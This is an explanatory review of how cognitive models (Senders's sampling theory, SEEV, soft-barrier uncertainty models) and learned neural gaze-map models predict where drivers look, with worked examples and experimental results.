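# Modelling driver attention for automated driving: cognitive models and learned saliency models

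## What does a model of driver attention predict?

A model of driver attention is a formula or computer program that predicts where a driver looks, and sometimes when. Psychologists use such models to explain why drivers miss hazards. Engineers use them to lay out instrument panels, to monitor drivers and, more recently, to help automated vehicles identify what matters in a street scene. There are two broad families: cognitive models, which predict gaze from stated assumptions about the driver's tasks, expectations, rewards or beliefs, and data-driven models, usually neural networks, which learn to predict gaze from recorded examples. The two families mostly predict different quantities, so any comparison between them has to start from that difference.

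Suppose a driver has stopped at a junction without traffic lights and wants to turn left onto a busier road. Cars and one motorcycle approach from both sides. A pedestrian stands at the kerb of the road the driver is about to enter. A bright billboard with moving pictures stands on the far side of the junction, and a display inside the car has just lit up with a message. The driver can look directly at only one of these at a time and will pull out within a few seconds.

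### Why the eye has to move

People see sharply only with the fovea, the central patch of the retina. It covers about 2 degrees of the visual field, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, and acuity declines with distance from it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review of a decade of research, estimates that the whole field is over 200 degrees wide and 125 degrees high, and that the periphery makes up more than 95% of it. To see the motorcycle in detail, the driver has to look directly at it. The eyes move in fast jumps, called saccades, and rest between them in fixations.

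A fixation lasts about 200 to 250 milliseconds, which is too short to identify everything near the point of gaze. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) estimated this limit for a laboratory search display with about 17 letters close enough to the fixated point to be legible. Even at 40 to 50 items per second, the highest rate they think anyone would propose, a person could identify only 8 to 12 of those letters before the eyes moved on. Time is also limited at a junction. Earlier research that *The Effects of an In-vehicle Collision Warning System* cites found that drivers need 1.8 to 2.9 seconds to identify approaching vehicles before they leave the stop line. That allows perhaps seven to fourteen fixations, ignoring the time the eyes take to move between them.

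But drivers also use the rest of the visual field. *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022) reviewed 60 studies of driving, walking and flying, and found that people use peripheral vision to monitor their surroundings and guide their movements, as well as to choose where to look next. Drivers stay in their lane using road markings they are not looking at. In one experiment, people detected a hazard 200 to 400 milliseconds before they looked directly at it.

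Peripheral vision is poor for identifying things. Objects close together there are hard to tell apart, an effect vision scientists call crowding. The driver at the junction may notice someone at the kerb, and even which way that person faces, without being able to tell who it is. In experiments, drivers forced to rely on peripheral vision also reacted late when the car in front braked.

### Gaze is not attention

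An eye tracker records where a driver looks. Attention, the selection of some information for further processing, can shift while the eyes stay still, which psychologists call covert attention. A driver can also look in the right place without attending to what is there.

Road-safety researchers call that failure "looked but failed to see". After a collision, drivers often insist that they looked toward the motorcyclist and saw nobody. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reproduced something like this in a driving simulator. In the third experiment, 45 drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and decided when to cross a junction. As a driver began to pull out in front of approaching traffic, the experimenters blanked the screen and asked what vehicles were there. Sixteen drivers failed to report a motorcycle, and 11 of them had fixated it.

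Those 11 drivers had looked at the forgotten motorcycle about as long as they looked at one they did report. But when they forgot it, they made more head movements between their last look at it and pulling out (1.55 on average, against 0.64), and more time passed (2.2 seconds, against 1.0). Robbins and colleagues suggest that later views overwrote the motorcycle in short-term memory. Eleven drivers is a small group, and a fixation does not prove that the brain registered the motorcycle, as the researchers concede. Still, nobody could have detected the danger by measuring how long a driver looked at the motorcycle.

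*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several failures that look alike to an observer. A driver may never look close enough to a motorcycle to resolve it, may look at it without gathering enough evidence to recognise it, or may recognise it but forget it before acting. Gaze data can help distinguish the first failure from the other two, but can do little to tell those two apart.

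It is also a mistake to assume that drivers have not seen an object because they did not fixate it. Strelau and Deml (2026), in *Confident but incomplete*, had 31 people drive through unsigned T-junctions in a simulator, where three vehicles met and each owed priority to another. On the approach, drivers often did not fixate at least one of the other two vehicles. Strelau and Deml infer that these drivers often did not visually process the full conflict. Drivers also rarely rated the situation as ambiguous, which is consistent with that inference, but they could have seen the other car in their peripheral vision. *Gaze movements and spatial working memory in collision avoidance* describes a participant at a simulated intersection who correctly detected a coming collision in one trial without a relevant fixation on the other car, and missed a collision in another trial despite fixating the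 car.

Researchers can record a glance correctly and still not know its purpose. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, describe a driver who approaches a junction, intending to go straight on, and glances right. The driver's gaze lands on a cyclist who is riding away. An analyst could record "right", "cyclist" or "checked for traffic from the right", but only the last captures what the driver was doing. The cyclist was irrelevant to the driver, who needed to see that the road beside the cyclist was empty. So even a model that reproduced every recorded fixation would be a model of gaze rather than attention. Researchers say "attention" anyway, which is harmless as long as nobody reads a prediction of where drivers look as a prediction of what they know.

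### What steers the eye

Bottom-up guidance comes from the scene, so the billboard draws the driver's eye because it is bright and moving. Top-down guidance comes from what the driver is trying to do. It directs attention towards the motorcycle, which is small and hard to spot among signposts and road markings but determines whether the turn is safe.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos collect evidence that top-down guidance plays a large part in driving. Drivers checked the speedometer more often when experimenters told them to prioritise holding their speed over following the car in front. They searched the road about as widely at night as by day, although darkness hides much of what would otherwise catch the eye. In change-detection tests using traffic scenes, participants missed changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs.

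How much each influence contributes remains an open problem, partly because the two often draw gaze to the same place. Engineers deliberately make traffic lights, signs and brake lights conspicuous. A driver may look at a brake light because the task requires it or because the light is bright, and the gaze recording looks the same either way. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving* encounters this difficulty with headlamps and tail lights, and finds that the driving task's influence on gaze is clearest at intersections. Some researchers add a further influence, selection history, which means that people look where looking has been useful before. For instance, drivers who also ride motorcycles make fewer errors with motorcycles at junctions.

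### Three kinds of prediction

A model can predict how a driver divides looking time, or dwell time, among areas of interest that the researcher defines. For the waiting driver, it might predict 35% for the road to the left, 35% for the road to the right, 15% for the pedestrian, 10% for the road ahead and 5% for the display (the numbers are invented). The best-known example is SEEV, which computes such shares from salience, effort, expectancy and value.

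Shares of gaze time do not capture the order of glances. A driver who looks left for four seconds and then right for four has the same shares as one who alternates every second, but the first pulls out with a view of the left-hand road that is four seconds old. The motorcycle experiment suggests that this delay matters. Other models therefore predict when gaze leaves one area, where it goes, and how soon it returns. Only a model that predicts timing can show that most drivers at junctions glance both ways but few look again once they have begun to move, which is their last good chance to stop.

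A gaze map drops the hand-drawn areas altogether. For each frame of a road video the model outputs an image-sized grid, with high values where people are likely to look. *DiffAttn (2026)*, a recent gaze-map network, shows how researchers build the target that such a network has to match. They start from a grid *F* that holds 1 at every fixated point and 0 elsewhere, smear each point into a soft blob with a Gaussian filter *G*, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

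S = rescale(G ∗ F)

The paper describes the values as probabilities of fixation. Strictly, they are relative values, because this rescaling always sets the brightest point to 1 and the whole map need not add up to 1. A driver looks at only one place at a time, so a map with one blob on the motorcycle and another on the pedestrian shows uncertainty about where one driver is looking, or the spread of gaze across several drivers.

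Cognitive models usually predict dwell shares or glance timing, and data-driven models usually predict gaze maps, though neither has to. Adding up a gaze map over the motorcycle across frames gives something close to a dwell share, but a dwell share of 35% for "the road to the left" cannot be turned back into a map. A gaze map drawn on video of the road ahead cannot include a glance at the message on the in-car display, because the camera does not film the display. A dwell-share model can include that glance by adding one more area.

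Gaze estimation, a related task that goes by similar names, determines where a particular driver is looking now, typically from a camera pointed at the face. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes how gaze estimation has progressed from sorting gaze into a few zones of the cabin's field of view to placing gaze points and heatmaps on the road scene. A prediction model can work without seeing the face because it predicts where a driver would be likely to look.

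### "Saliency" and "attention" have several meanings

In vision science, saliency or salience usually means how strongly something stands out from its surroundings. *CoCAtt* (2021), which introduces a dataset of driver gaze, describes early saliency models as using low-level features such as colour, intensity and orientation. The billboard would probably rank highest on those features.

In the literature on driver gaze, a "saliency map" is more often a gaze map, which predicts where people look for any reason. In such a map, a motorcycle can score higher than a more conspicuous billboard. The name reflects the origins of driver-gaze models in research on bottom-up saliency, which have affected how the models are built. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023) observe in *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* that most of these models apply techniques developed for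 bottom-up saliency and do not explicitly consider what the driver is doing.

In research on explaining neural networks, a "saliency map" shows which pixels most influenced a network's output, rather than where a person would look. One simple method measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. If a network's output is that the car should wait, the map might highlight the pedestrian, or a patch of kerb that happened to appear with pedestrians in the training data.

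The word "attention" can mislead in a similar way. A transformer, a common type of neural network, contains attention layers, which compute how much each piece of the input should contribute to the processing of every other piece. *DiffAttn* uses a transformer to process the road image and outputs a map of predicted human attention. The weights computed in its attention layers are intermediate calculations and need not resemble anyone's gaze.

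### Two ends of a range

In their 2021 review, Kotseruba and Tsotsos contrast analytical models, which start from hypotheses about why people look, with practical ones, which learn patterns of gaze implicitly from large datasets. This roughly matches the distinction between cognitive and data-driven models, which is a matter of degree. The designer of a cognitive model has to set its weights, and may fit them to recorded gaze. The designer of a network may supply the driver's intended manoeuvre as an input, which makes it a combined model. *Gated Driver Attention Predictor* (2023) lists "cognitive-conditioned" approaches, which take account of the driver's distraction or intention, as a separate group. For any given model, it is useful to ask how much of the predicted looking follows from assumptions that a person wrote down, and how much from examples.

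The main names and dates, with the early vision-science entries as *Salience Models*, a review of bottom-up models, cites them:

- 1967: Yarbus, *Eye Movements and Vision*; Senders and colleagues, visual occlusion in driving
- 1970: Mourant and Rockwell, eye movements on the road
- 1980: Treisman and Gelade, feature-integration theory
- 1985: Koch and Ullman, shifts in visual attention
- 1998: Itti, Koch and Niebur, saliency model
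- Early 2000s: Wickens and colleagues, SEEV
- 2014: Johnson and colleagues, reward and uncertainty model
- 2018: DR(eye)VE and BDD-A, driver-gaze datasets
- 2021: *CoCAtt*
- 2022: *Look Both Ways*
- 2023: *Gated Driver Attention Predictor*; Kotseruba and Tsotsos, task and context model
- 2024: SCOUT+
- March 2026: *DiffAttn*
- April 2026: *From Scene to Object* (2026)

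## How did early models explain where drivers look?

The first models of where drivers look came from research on instrument panels. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders proposed that people look at something about as often as its rate of change requires. He then tested a related idea on drivers while repeatedly blocking their view of the road. Christopher Wickens and colleagues, who studied pilots, later developed the SEEV model, which combines rate of change with how noticeable something is, the effort of looking at it and the value of the information it provides. A reader can calculate the model's predictions by hand.

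### Sampling a moving pointer

An older explanation was that people look most at what is most important. Around 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and treated the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Senders instead started from how fast an instrument's reading changes. He borrowed the sampling theorem from communication engineering, as Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) recount in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*.

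The theorem concerns a signal that someone observes only at intervals. If the fastest component of the signal completes W cycles per second, the observer needs at least 2W samples per second to reconstruct it. Engineers call W the signal's bandwidth and measure it in hertz (cycles per second). Take a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.32 Hz, whose fastest back-and-forth swing lasts about three seconds:

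looks per second = 2 × 0.32 = 0.64

The observer has to look about every 1.6 seconds. With only one look per swing, the observer could see the pointer in the same place each time, and it would seem to stand still. For a slower pointer, at 0.08 Hz, one look every 6.25 seconds is enough.

In the experiment that Senders published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. The pointers moved unpredictably, and the students pressed a key whenever one crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day on 30 days, and Senders analysed three minutes of film of their eyes from each hour. Looking rose almost in a straight line with bandwidth:

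looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

For the 0.32 Hz pointer this gives 0.83 looks per second, somewhat more than the theorem requires. The correlation was 0.98. Neville Moray later suggested that Fitts's pilots, too, might have looked at instruments because they moved fast rather than because they were important. Nobody could check, because Fitts and his colleagues had not recorded how the pointers moved.

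The theory did less well when Senders gave five high-school students six dials. Their looks per second still rose linearly with a pointer's bandwidth, W, but the line was much flatter: 0.18 + 0.61W. The theorem required 0.96 looks per second at the fastest pointer (0.48 Hz), but the students made about 0.47. At the slowest (0.03 Hz), it required 0.06 and they made about 0.20. The bandwidths added up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments, so the theorem required the same total of 2.4 looks per second from both groups.

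Senders thought the students might forget where the slow pointers were and look back to refresh their memory. He also considered that people can read a pointer's speed as well as its position in one look, which halves the number of looks the theorem requires. This cannot explain why the two experiments differed, because people can read speed on four dials too.

Looking at a fixed rate would also be an odd way to monitor instruments, because someone who has just seen a pointer close to its limit has reason to look back sooner than someone who saw it far away. Senders proposed models in which the timing of the next look depends on the last reading, which he called conditional sampling. He could not test them because he had no synchronised record of eye movements and pointer positions. In 1966, Jaime Carbonell went further and treated the instruments as a queue, in which looking at one means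 postponing the rest, and the risk attached to each unwatched instrument grows with time. He defined that risk as the probability that the pointer crosses its limit multiplied by the seriousness of the consequences if it does. His model therefore brought back the importance of each instrument, which Fitts had emphasised, alongside its rate of change.

### Driving with the view blocked

Unlike an instrument dial, a road has no single signal whose bandwidth an experimenter can set. Eye trackers were also hard to obtain before the 1970s, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos note. Senders therefore blocked drivers' view of the road and measured how long they could drive without it.

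Senders sandblasted the visor of a motorcycle helmet so that it let in light but no detail. A driver wore the helmet on a public highway while a vacuum-tube timer raised the visor for a quarter of a second, half a second or longer. Senders described the timer in a *Boston Globe* interview, excerpted in Improbable Research's *Interview with Distracted-Driving Pioneer Senders* (2011).

Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*, assumed that drivers attend to the road only intermittently. In their model, the driver becomes less certain between looks about where the car is on the road and whether another vehicle or an obstacle has appeared. When that uncertainty passes a threshold, the driver looks again. The researchers used the model to predict how the time between looks should depend on speed. They called it "a fair approximation of actual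 behavior" and left open whether it was good enough for designing roads or vehicles.

*The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited* (Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2016) describes four early experiments, two on an interstate highway and two on a racetrack. In some, the driver held a set speed and raised a visor to see the road whenever he felt he had to. In others, the experimenters fixed the blind intervals and the driver chose the speed. With both methods, higher speeds went with shorter blind intervals. Half a second of sight between blind intervals seemed to be enough for an experienced driver to keep control on those roads.

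Kujala and colleagues restate the theory in a form that is easy to follow. Suppose the road contains D relevant events per metre, such as a bend to steer through or a car to check. A driver travelling at V metres per second without looking for T seconds builds up uncertainty

U = D × V × T

and looks again when U reaches a personal limit, Umax. The longest tolerable blind time is therefore Umax/(D × V), which shrinks as speed rises. The distance covered in that time is V × T, and here the speed cancels out:

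blind distance = Umax/D

For example, if the limit were six events and the road had one event every five metres, the driver would cover 30 metres without seeing the road. On a road with twice as many events, the distance would be 15 metres. The predicted distance does not depend on speed, which fits data from one of the 1967 drivers, identified as J.W.S. (also Senders's initials). He covered about 30 metres without seeing the road, whatever his speed. At that distance, he would need to look again after about 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.1 seconds at 100 km/h.

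Results from one driver on one road are weak evidence. Kujala and colleagues tested 97 drivers in a simulator that reproduced Finnish suburban roads and highways, and let them choose their speed and when to see the road. The distance people drove blind varied with how demanding the surroundings were, while the time they drove blind varied less. That makes sense if drivers slow down where more is happening to keep the number of events per second tolerable. Driving experience unexpectedly had little effect on how far people chose to drive blind, although more experienced drivers kept their lane better over similar distances.

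Later work supports the general idea. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) covers 57 studies that blocked drivers' vision. Drivers accepted less time without sight at higher speeds, in narrower lanes and on sharper bends. They accepted more on motorways than in towns, despite the higher speeds. They also kept a margin, and in one study they looked again after about 40% of the time the car would have taken to leave its lane.

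The uncertainty model's weak point is its threshold, which researchers infer from the same blind intervals it is supposed to explain. A long interval can mean that the road is empty or that the driver tolerates more uncertainty, and Kujala and colleagues report large differences between individuals that researchers have only partly explained. Blocking the whole view also doesn't show which part of it the driver needed. Later models of glance timing build on the uncertainty model, which explains when a driver has to look but not where the driver looks once the visor rises.

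Ronald Mourant and Thomas Rockwell began to answer this question in the early 1970s by tracking drivers' eye movements on real roads. As drivers got to know a route or gained driving experience, their fixations moved from the right-hand edge of the road towards the distance. They also had more time to check other things, such as the mirrors. Any theory of where drivers look therefore had to account for what they had learned to expect.

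### The dials again, with a better eye tracker

Almost nobody had repeated Senders's dial experiments before Eisma and colleagues did so with 86 university students. The students watched seven 90-second videos of six dials, with the bandwidths that Senders had used, and pressed the spacebar when a pointer crossed its limit. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second, compared with 12 film frames a second in Senders's 1960s work.

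On average, looks per second rose with bandwidth at nearly the slope Senders had found with six dials, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99. But Senders had explained the pattern by saying that observers learn each pointer's bandwidth. His participants trained for at least ten hours, and he wrote of his theory that "No novices need apply." The Delft students had practised for 20 seconds with a single dial, so they could hardly have learned the bandwidths of six pointers that changed places from one video to the next.

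In the synchronised recordings, students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at pointers that were moving fast at that moment. This suggests something much closer to the conditional sampling that Senders had been unable to test than to looking at a fixed rate.

The position of the dials also affected where people looked. The slope relating looks to bandwidth was 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel, but fell to 0.44 when the fast dials were in the corners and the slow ones were in the middle. People avoided long eye movements and, as a result, watched the slow central dials too often.

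A person has to know that a pointer is moving fast before they can look at it at the right moment. Senders had spaced his dials apart and made the pointers thin to stop people from reading them with peripheral vision. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested whether people still used peripheral vision. Their 33 participants watched the dials normally in half the trials. In the other half, they saw only a circle about 8 degrees wide that moved with their gaze and hid all the dials except the one they were looking at.

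The slope relating looks to bandwidth averaged 0.47 with the full view and 0.095 with the small window. Participants also detected fewer of the crossings with the small window (31%, compared with 47% with the full view). So a good part of what appears to be learned expectation in this task comes from motion in peripheral vision.

This does not rule out learning. Even with the small window, participants shifted their gaze towards the faster dials during each one-minute trial. Senders's students had up to 30 hours to do so, and drivers have years. But the experiment shows that a correlation between how often something changes and how often people look at it is not enough to establish that they look because they expect a change.

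### The four terms of SEEV

By the time of these replications, SEEV already had separate terms for the influences they uncovered. Wickens and colleagues developed it in the early 2000s to predict how pilots divide their gaze among instruments, and other researchers soon applied it to driving. A common descriptive form, meant to predict what people actually do, is

P(A) = sS − efEF + (exEX)(vV)

P(A) is the probability of attending to area A. The capital letters describe the area, and the lowercase letters are the weights on each influence.

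S stands for salience in the vision-science sense, so a moving billboard at a junction would score high and a mirror with nothing in it would score low.

EF stands for effort, the work needed to move the eyes to a location, and it has a minus sign because people avoid effort. Glancing from the road to a display just below the windscreen takes less effort than turning the head to check over a shoulder. Some definitions also include the person's current mental workload.

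Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something new to appear in the area. It comes directly from Senders's concept of bandwidth. Expectancy is high for traffic on the busier road, which changes from second to second, and low for the fuel gauge, which changes over hours.

V, value, is how useful it is to notice an event in an area, or how harmful it is to miss one. Modellers often split it into the relevance of the area to a task and the priority of that task. A speedometer is highly relevant to holding a speed, but it has little value while the driver's priority is avoiding a pedestrian.

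The formula's output, written P, is a score rather than a probability, because it can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Modellers therefore divide each area's score by the total for all areas to get its share of looking time.

The prescriptive form describes what a driver ought to do. An ideal observer would not look at a billboard because it flashes, or skip a mirror because it is a long way off, so salience and effort drop out:

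P(A) = EX × V

Published versions of the SEEV model differ. Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues, in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, give their prescriptive formula as salience × expectancy × relevance × priority, minus effort. They then set salience to 1 and effort to 0 for every area, which reduces the formula to expectancy times value. Some versions add expectancy and value instead of multiplying them. Wortelen, Lüdtke and Baumann compare both options for their own model in *Simulating Attention Distribution of a Driver Model*, and the choice matters more than it may seem to.

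### A worked example

This example uses three areas (the road ahead, a mirror and a display). It leaves out salience and effort, and gives each area an invented rating for expectancy and for value.

| Area | Expectancy | Value | Product | Share of looking | Share with a busier display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | 3 | 3 | 9 | 60% | 50% |
| Mirror | 2 | 2 | 4 | 27% | 22% |
| Display | 2 | 1 | 2 | 13% | 28% |

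The products add up to 15, so the road gets 9/15, or 60%, of the looking time. If the display changes more often, so that its expectancy rises from 2 to 5, its product also rises from 2 to 5. The total becomes 18, and the display's share rises from 13% to 28%. The road's share falls to 50%, even though nothing about the road has changed.

The example also predicts that the display takes time from the road and the mirror in proportion, because they still divide the remaining time in the ratio 9 to 4. This could easily be wrong, since a careful driver might look at the road as much as before and give up only mirror checks. To represent that, a modeller would have to change the ratings as well.

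If the modeller adds the ratings instead of multiplying them, the scores are 6, 4 and 3, and the road gets 46% of the looking time. With the busier display, the scores become 6, 4 and 6, and the driver looks at the display as much as at the road. A billboard that changes constantly but has no value scores zero under multiplication, while under addition its score equals its expectancy. Multiplication seems to describe a sensible driver better, but it may not describe a bored driver better.

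### Tests against recorded gaze

Researchers usually test SEEV by fitting a line to the predicted and recorded shares. They report R², the proportion of variation in the recorded shares that the predictions account for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Horrey, Wickens and Consalus (2006) used a model based on ratings to predict where people looked while driving in a simulator and using in-vehicle displays, some mounted high in the driver's view and some lower down. Cassavaugh and colleagues report that the model's R² was above 0.90. When Horrey and colleagues shuffled the model's parameters at random, the fit became substantially worse, which is good evidence that the ratings contributed to the fit. But the model had only two areas, the display and everything outside the car. It could predict how much the display drew gaze away from the road, which was the practical question, but not what drivers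 looked at outside.

Cassavaugh and colleagues tested whether SEEV could predict how drivers divide their looking time. Eight experienced drivers drove about 18 km of simulated straight road with seven intersections as cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers first divided the view into three broad areas and ranked each for relevance, priority and expectancy, using the smallest whole numbers that kept the order. Multiplying the ranks gave the road ahead a score of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), the dashboard 2 (2 × 1 × 1) and everything else 4 (1 × 2 × 2). Each area's share of the total was its predicted share of looking time, which came to 82%, 6% and 12%. These predictions accounted for 75% of the variance.

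This result is respectable, but the test is easy to pass. Drivers on a straight road look mostly ahead, so any ratings that ranked the road well above other areas would have fitted fairly well.

For the intersections, the researchers treated each vehicle, signal and sign as its own area and divided each crossing into seven three-second periods. A separate group of experienced drivers had rated pictures of the objects for salience, expectancy and value. This time the average R² was 0.034, compared with 0.062 for randomly chosen parameters, so neither fit the data.

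The ratings for one of these periods show how the predictions went wrong. An ambulance was rated 1 for relevance, 4 for priority and 3 for expectancy, giving a product of 12. The product was 8 for the area straight ahead, 3 for a green traffic light and 1 for a speed limit sign. If those were the only four areas, the model would predict that drivers spent half their looking time on the ambulance. But none of the vehicles in the experiment was a hazard, and drivers had little reason to keep looking at the ambulance once they had seen that it was not on a collision course. A single fixation of a quarter of a second is about 8% of a three-second period, and most drivers spent little or no time looking at the objects the researchers had marked.

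Cassavaugh and colleagues similarly suggest that future versions should rate a vehicle by its position, heading and speed. They also doubt whether people can accurately report what holds their attention. The study was small, and it did not test the full formula because it left out salience and effort. Still, unusual drivers are unlikely to explain the failure, since the same eight drivers produced the good fit with three areas. Value seems reasonably stable for a region such as "the road ahead" but much less stable for a particular vehicle, which can stop being important after one look.

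### Limits and two extensions

SEEV does no image processing, so a person has to define the areas, mark them in the scene and rate them. This is manageable for a fixed dashboard, but on a street every new vehicle needs its own area and ratings. At the intersections, the researchers had to redefine the areas every three seconds.

The modeller also sets the weights and ratings by hand, and the theory does not determine which numbers are right. With ratings of 3, 2 and 1, the gap between "high" and "medium" depends only on the modeller's choice of numbers. In the example above, giving the road a 4 for value instead of a 3 would raise its share from 60% to 67%.

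The four terms are also hard to separate. Eisma and colleagues point out that speed makes a pointer more salient, so expectancy and salience rise together, and that people may assume a fast-moving dial is more important. A model could therefore correctly predict how long people look at something but be wrong about why, as with the brake light that is both bright and important.

Finally, the basic model predicts only totals, which leave out the order and timing of glances.

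N-SEEV, which Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues presented in 2009, partly addresses this by letting salience change over time. A warning light can become more salient when it comes on, instead of having one fixed rating. This suits questions about noticing, such as whether a pilot or driver will detect an alert, where an average over several minutes is of little use.

The Adaptive Information Expectancy model estimates expectancy during a simulated drive, so nobody has to rate how often the lane position or the display will supply something new. Wortelen, Baumann and Lüdtke (2013), in *Dynamic Simulation and prediction of drivers' attention distribution*, built it into a cognitive architecture, a program that simulates human thought as a set of rules acting on what the simulated person sees and remembers. Their simulated driver has rules for its tasks, one of which might be to steer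 back when the car drifts towards the lane marking. An event occurs whenever such a rule uses visual information. The program counts these events for each task while it drives and uses the counts to direct its gaze.

Wortelen and colleagues compared the model with 21 people in a driving simulator. They varied how often events occurred in the driving task and in an artificial second task, and which of the two had priority. The new model and ordinary SEEV predicted shares of looking time about equally well. Because the new model simulates gaze step by step, it also predicted how often people looked at each area and how often their gaze moved between areas, neither of which SEEV predicts.

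For predicting only how much a new display will distract drivers, that result favours the simpler model, which needs just a few ratings and simple arithmetic. The simulation is more useful when the order of glances matters, but someone still has to write its task rules. A simulated driver with rules only for steering and following the car in front would register no events from a pedestrian at the kerb, so it would never learn to expect pedestrians there.

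## How do cognitive models decide when a driver looks?

SEEV leaves out how long each glance lasts and what ends it. Both matter for safety, because a car at 80 km/h travels about 110 metres during a five-second glance at a display. To predict when a driver looks, a model needs a quantity that changes between looks. Cognitive models have used the driver's growing uncertainty about a neglected task, the driver's sense of passing time, and the information the next look would provide.

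### Tasks that compete for a look

Senders's model of driving with the view blocked had one uncertainty, about the road, and one threshold. In 2003, Sprague and Ballard proposed a model with a separate uncertainty for each task. *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements in a virtual driving task* (Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked for a simulated person walking along a pavement. One module of the program kept the walker near the centre, another avoided obstacles and a third picked up certain objects.

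Each module estimates only what its own task requires, such as the distance to the centre of the pavement, and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. The eyes can serve only one module at a time. That module gets a new measurement, while the others extrapolate from their last ones and become less certain. The program has also learned by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring, so it can estimate how much each module would gain from a new measurement and direct gaze to the one that would gain the most.

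In this scheme, drivers check something they are unsure about only when a mistake would have serious consequences. A driver with half a tank of fuel may be unsure of the gauge's exact reading and still have no reason to check it.

Sprague and Ballard designed the model as a sensible method for an artificial agent and did not base it on human eye movements. Sullivan and colleagues, including Ballard and Mary Hayhoe, therefore tested whether people's gaze depends on both factors. Participants wore a head-mounted display and drove along a virtual city street. They had to stay two car lengths behind a red sports car while holding a speed of 40 mph. The sports car averaged slightly under 40 mph and kept changing speed, so the two tasks conflicted.

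Before each drive, the experimenters told participants which task mattered more. In half the drives, the software made the car behave as if it had a mechanical fault by adding a random amount, up to half the pedal's range, to the accelerator signal every fifth of a second.

When speed had priority, this noise raised the speedometer's share of looking from 24% to 34%. Each look at it became about 160 milliseconds longer, and the average gap between looks shrank from 2.3 to 1.6 seconds. When following had priority, the noise had no detectable effect on any of these measures, although it made the car's speed similarly erratic. This difference is hard to explain by conspicuousness, because a jumping needle stands out equally in both cases, but drivers looked at it more only when they had a reason to care about their speed.

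One result fits the theory less well. The noise also made the distance to the sports car more variable, so drivers who gave priority to following should have looked at that car more, but they did not. Sullivan and colleagues suggest this was because the speedometer showed the disturbance immediately, while the distance changed gradually. These drivers also already spent about 84% of their looking on the sports car, which left little room for an increase.

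The findings come from a small, selective sample of 16 students who relied on the speedometer. Of the original 34, ten could not complete the drives or gave a poor eye-tracking signal. The researchers excluded eight more who had fixated the speedometer fewer than seven times in at least one drive, possibly because these students judged their speed from the motion of the scene.

### The soft barrier rule

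*Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task* (Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into a model of individual looks and compared the model with the same recordings. The simulated driver has three modules, one each for holding a speed, following the car in front and staying in the lane. Each module steers or accelerates according to its own estimates, so the driving gets worse if an estimate goes too long without an update.

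*A soft barrier model for predicting human visuomotor behavior in a driving task* (Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2013), an earlier conference paper, sets out the calculation. For each module, the program keeps ten possible errors in the estimate. It adds a small random step to each 60 times a second, so they drift further from zero. Their typical size (the root mean square) is the module's uncertainty, σ. On average, σ grows with the square root of time, so a task the driver has neglected for four times as long is twice as uncertain.

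Each module also has a threshold, ρ, which represents how much uncertainty the driver tolerates in that task. A low threshold means a high priority. About three times a second, the program subtracts each threshold from the matching uncertainty:

ζᵢ = σᵢ − ρᵢ

It then converts the results into the probability that task i gets the next look:

pᵢ = exp(ζᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ζⱼ)

The sum runs over all the tasks, so the probabilities add up to 1. Here is one such choice, with invented numbers:

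| Task | Uncertainty σ | Threshold ρ | ζ | exp(ζ) | Chance of next look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 60% |
| Follow car | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 37% |
| Stay in lane | 0.5 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.08 | 3% |

The barrier is called "soft" because the choice of task is partly random. A task whose uncertainty has crossed its threshold will probably get the next look, but any task can get it. The chosen task's module receives the true values of whatever it tracks, and its errors shrink rapidly towards zero until the program picks another task. The researchers count several consecutive picks of the same task as one long look.

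The rule also reproduces the experiment's main result, that noise matters more in a high-priority task. Extra uncertainty multiplies the odds that a task gets the next look. If noise adds 1 to a task's uncertainty, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. This raises a 40% chance to 64%, but a 3% chance only to about 8%.

Johnson and colleagues compared the durations of the model's looks with those of the drivers using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and recorded distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. The model's average divergence from the drivers' combined distribution was 1.60. Individual drivers averaged 1.06, so the model was a somewhat worse match than a typical participant. The conference version had scored 2.20.

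A version that used only the priorities did much worse, at 4.43. Priorities do not change during a look, so without uncertainty the chance of looking away is the same after three seconds as after a third of a second. In the full model, a look removes the uncertainty that prompted it, while uncertainty about the other tasks keeps growing.

The researchers also tested a bottom-up saliency model by Itti and Koch and a model that simply favours the centre of the view. They compared these two models by the share of fixations on each object, so the KL figures do not rank them. Both put significantly fewer fixations on the car in front than people did, and more on the road and scenery. The soft barrier model's shares for that car and the speedometer did not differ significantly from people's.

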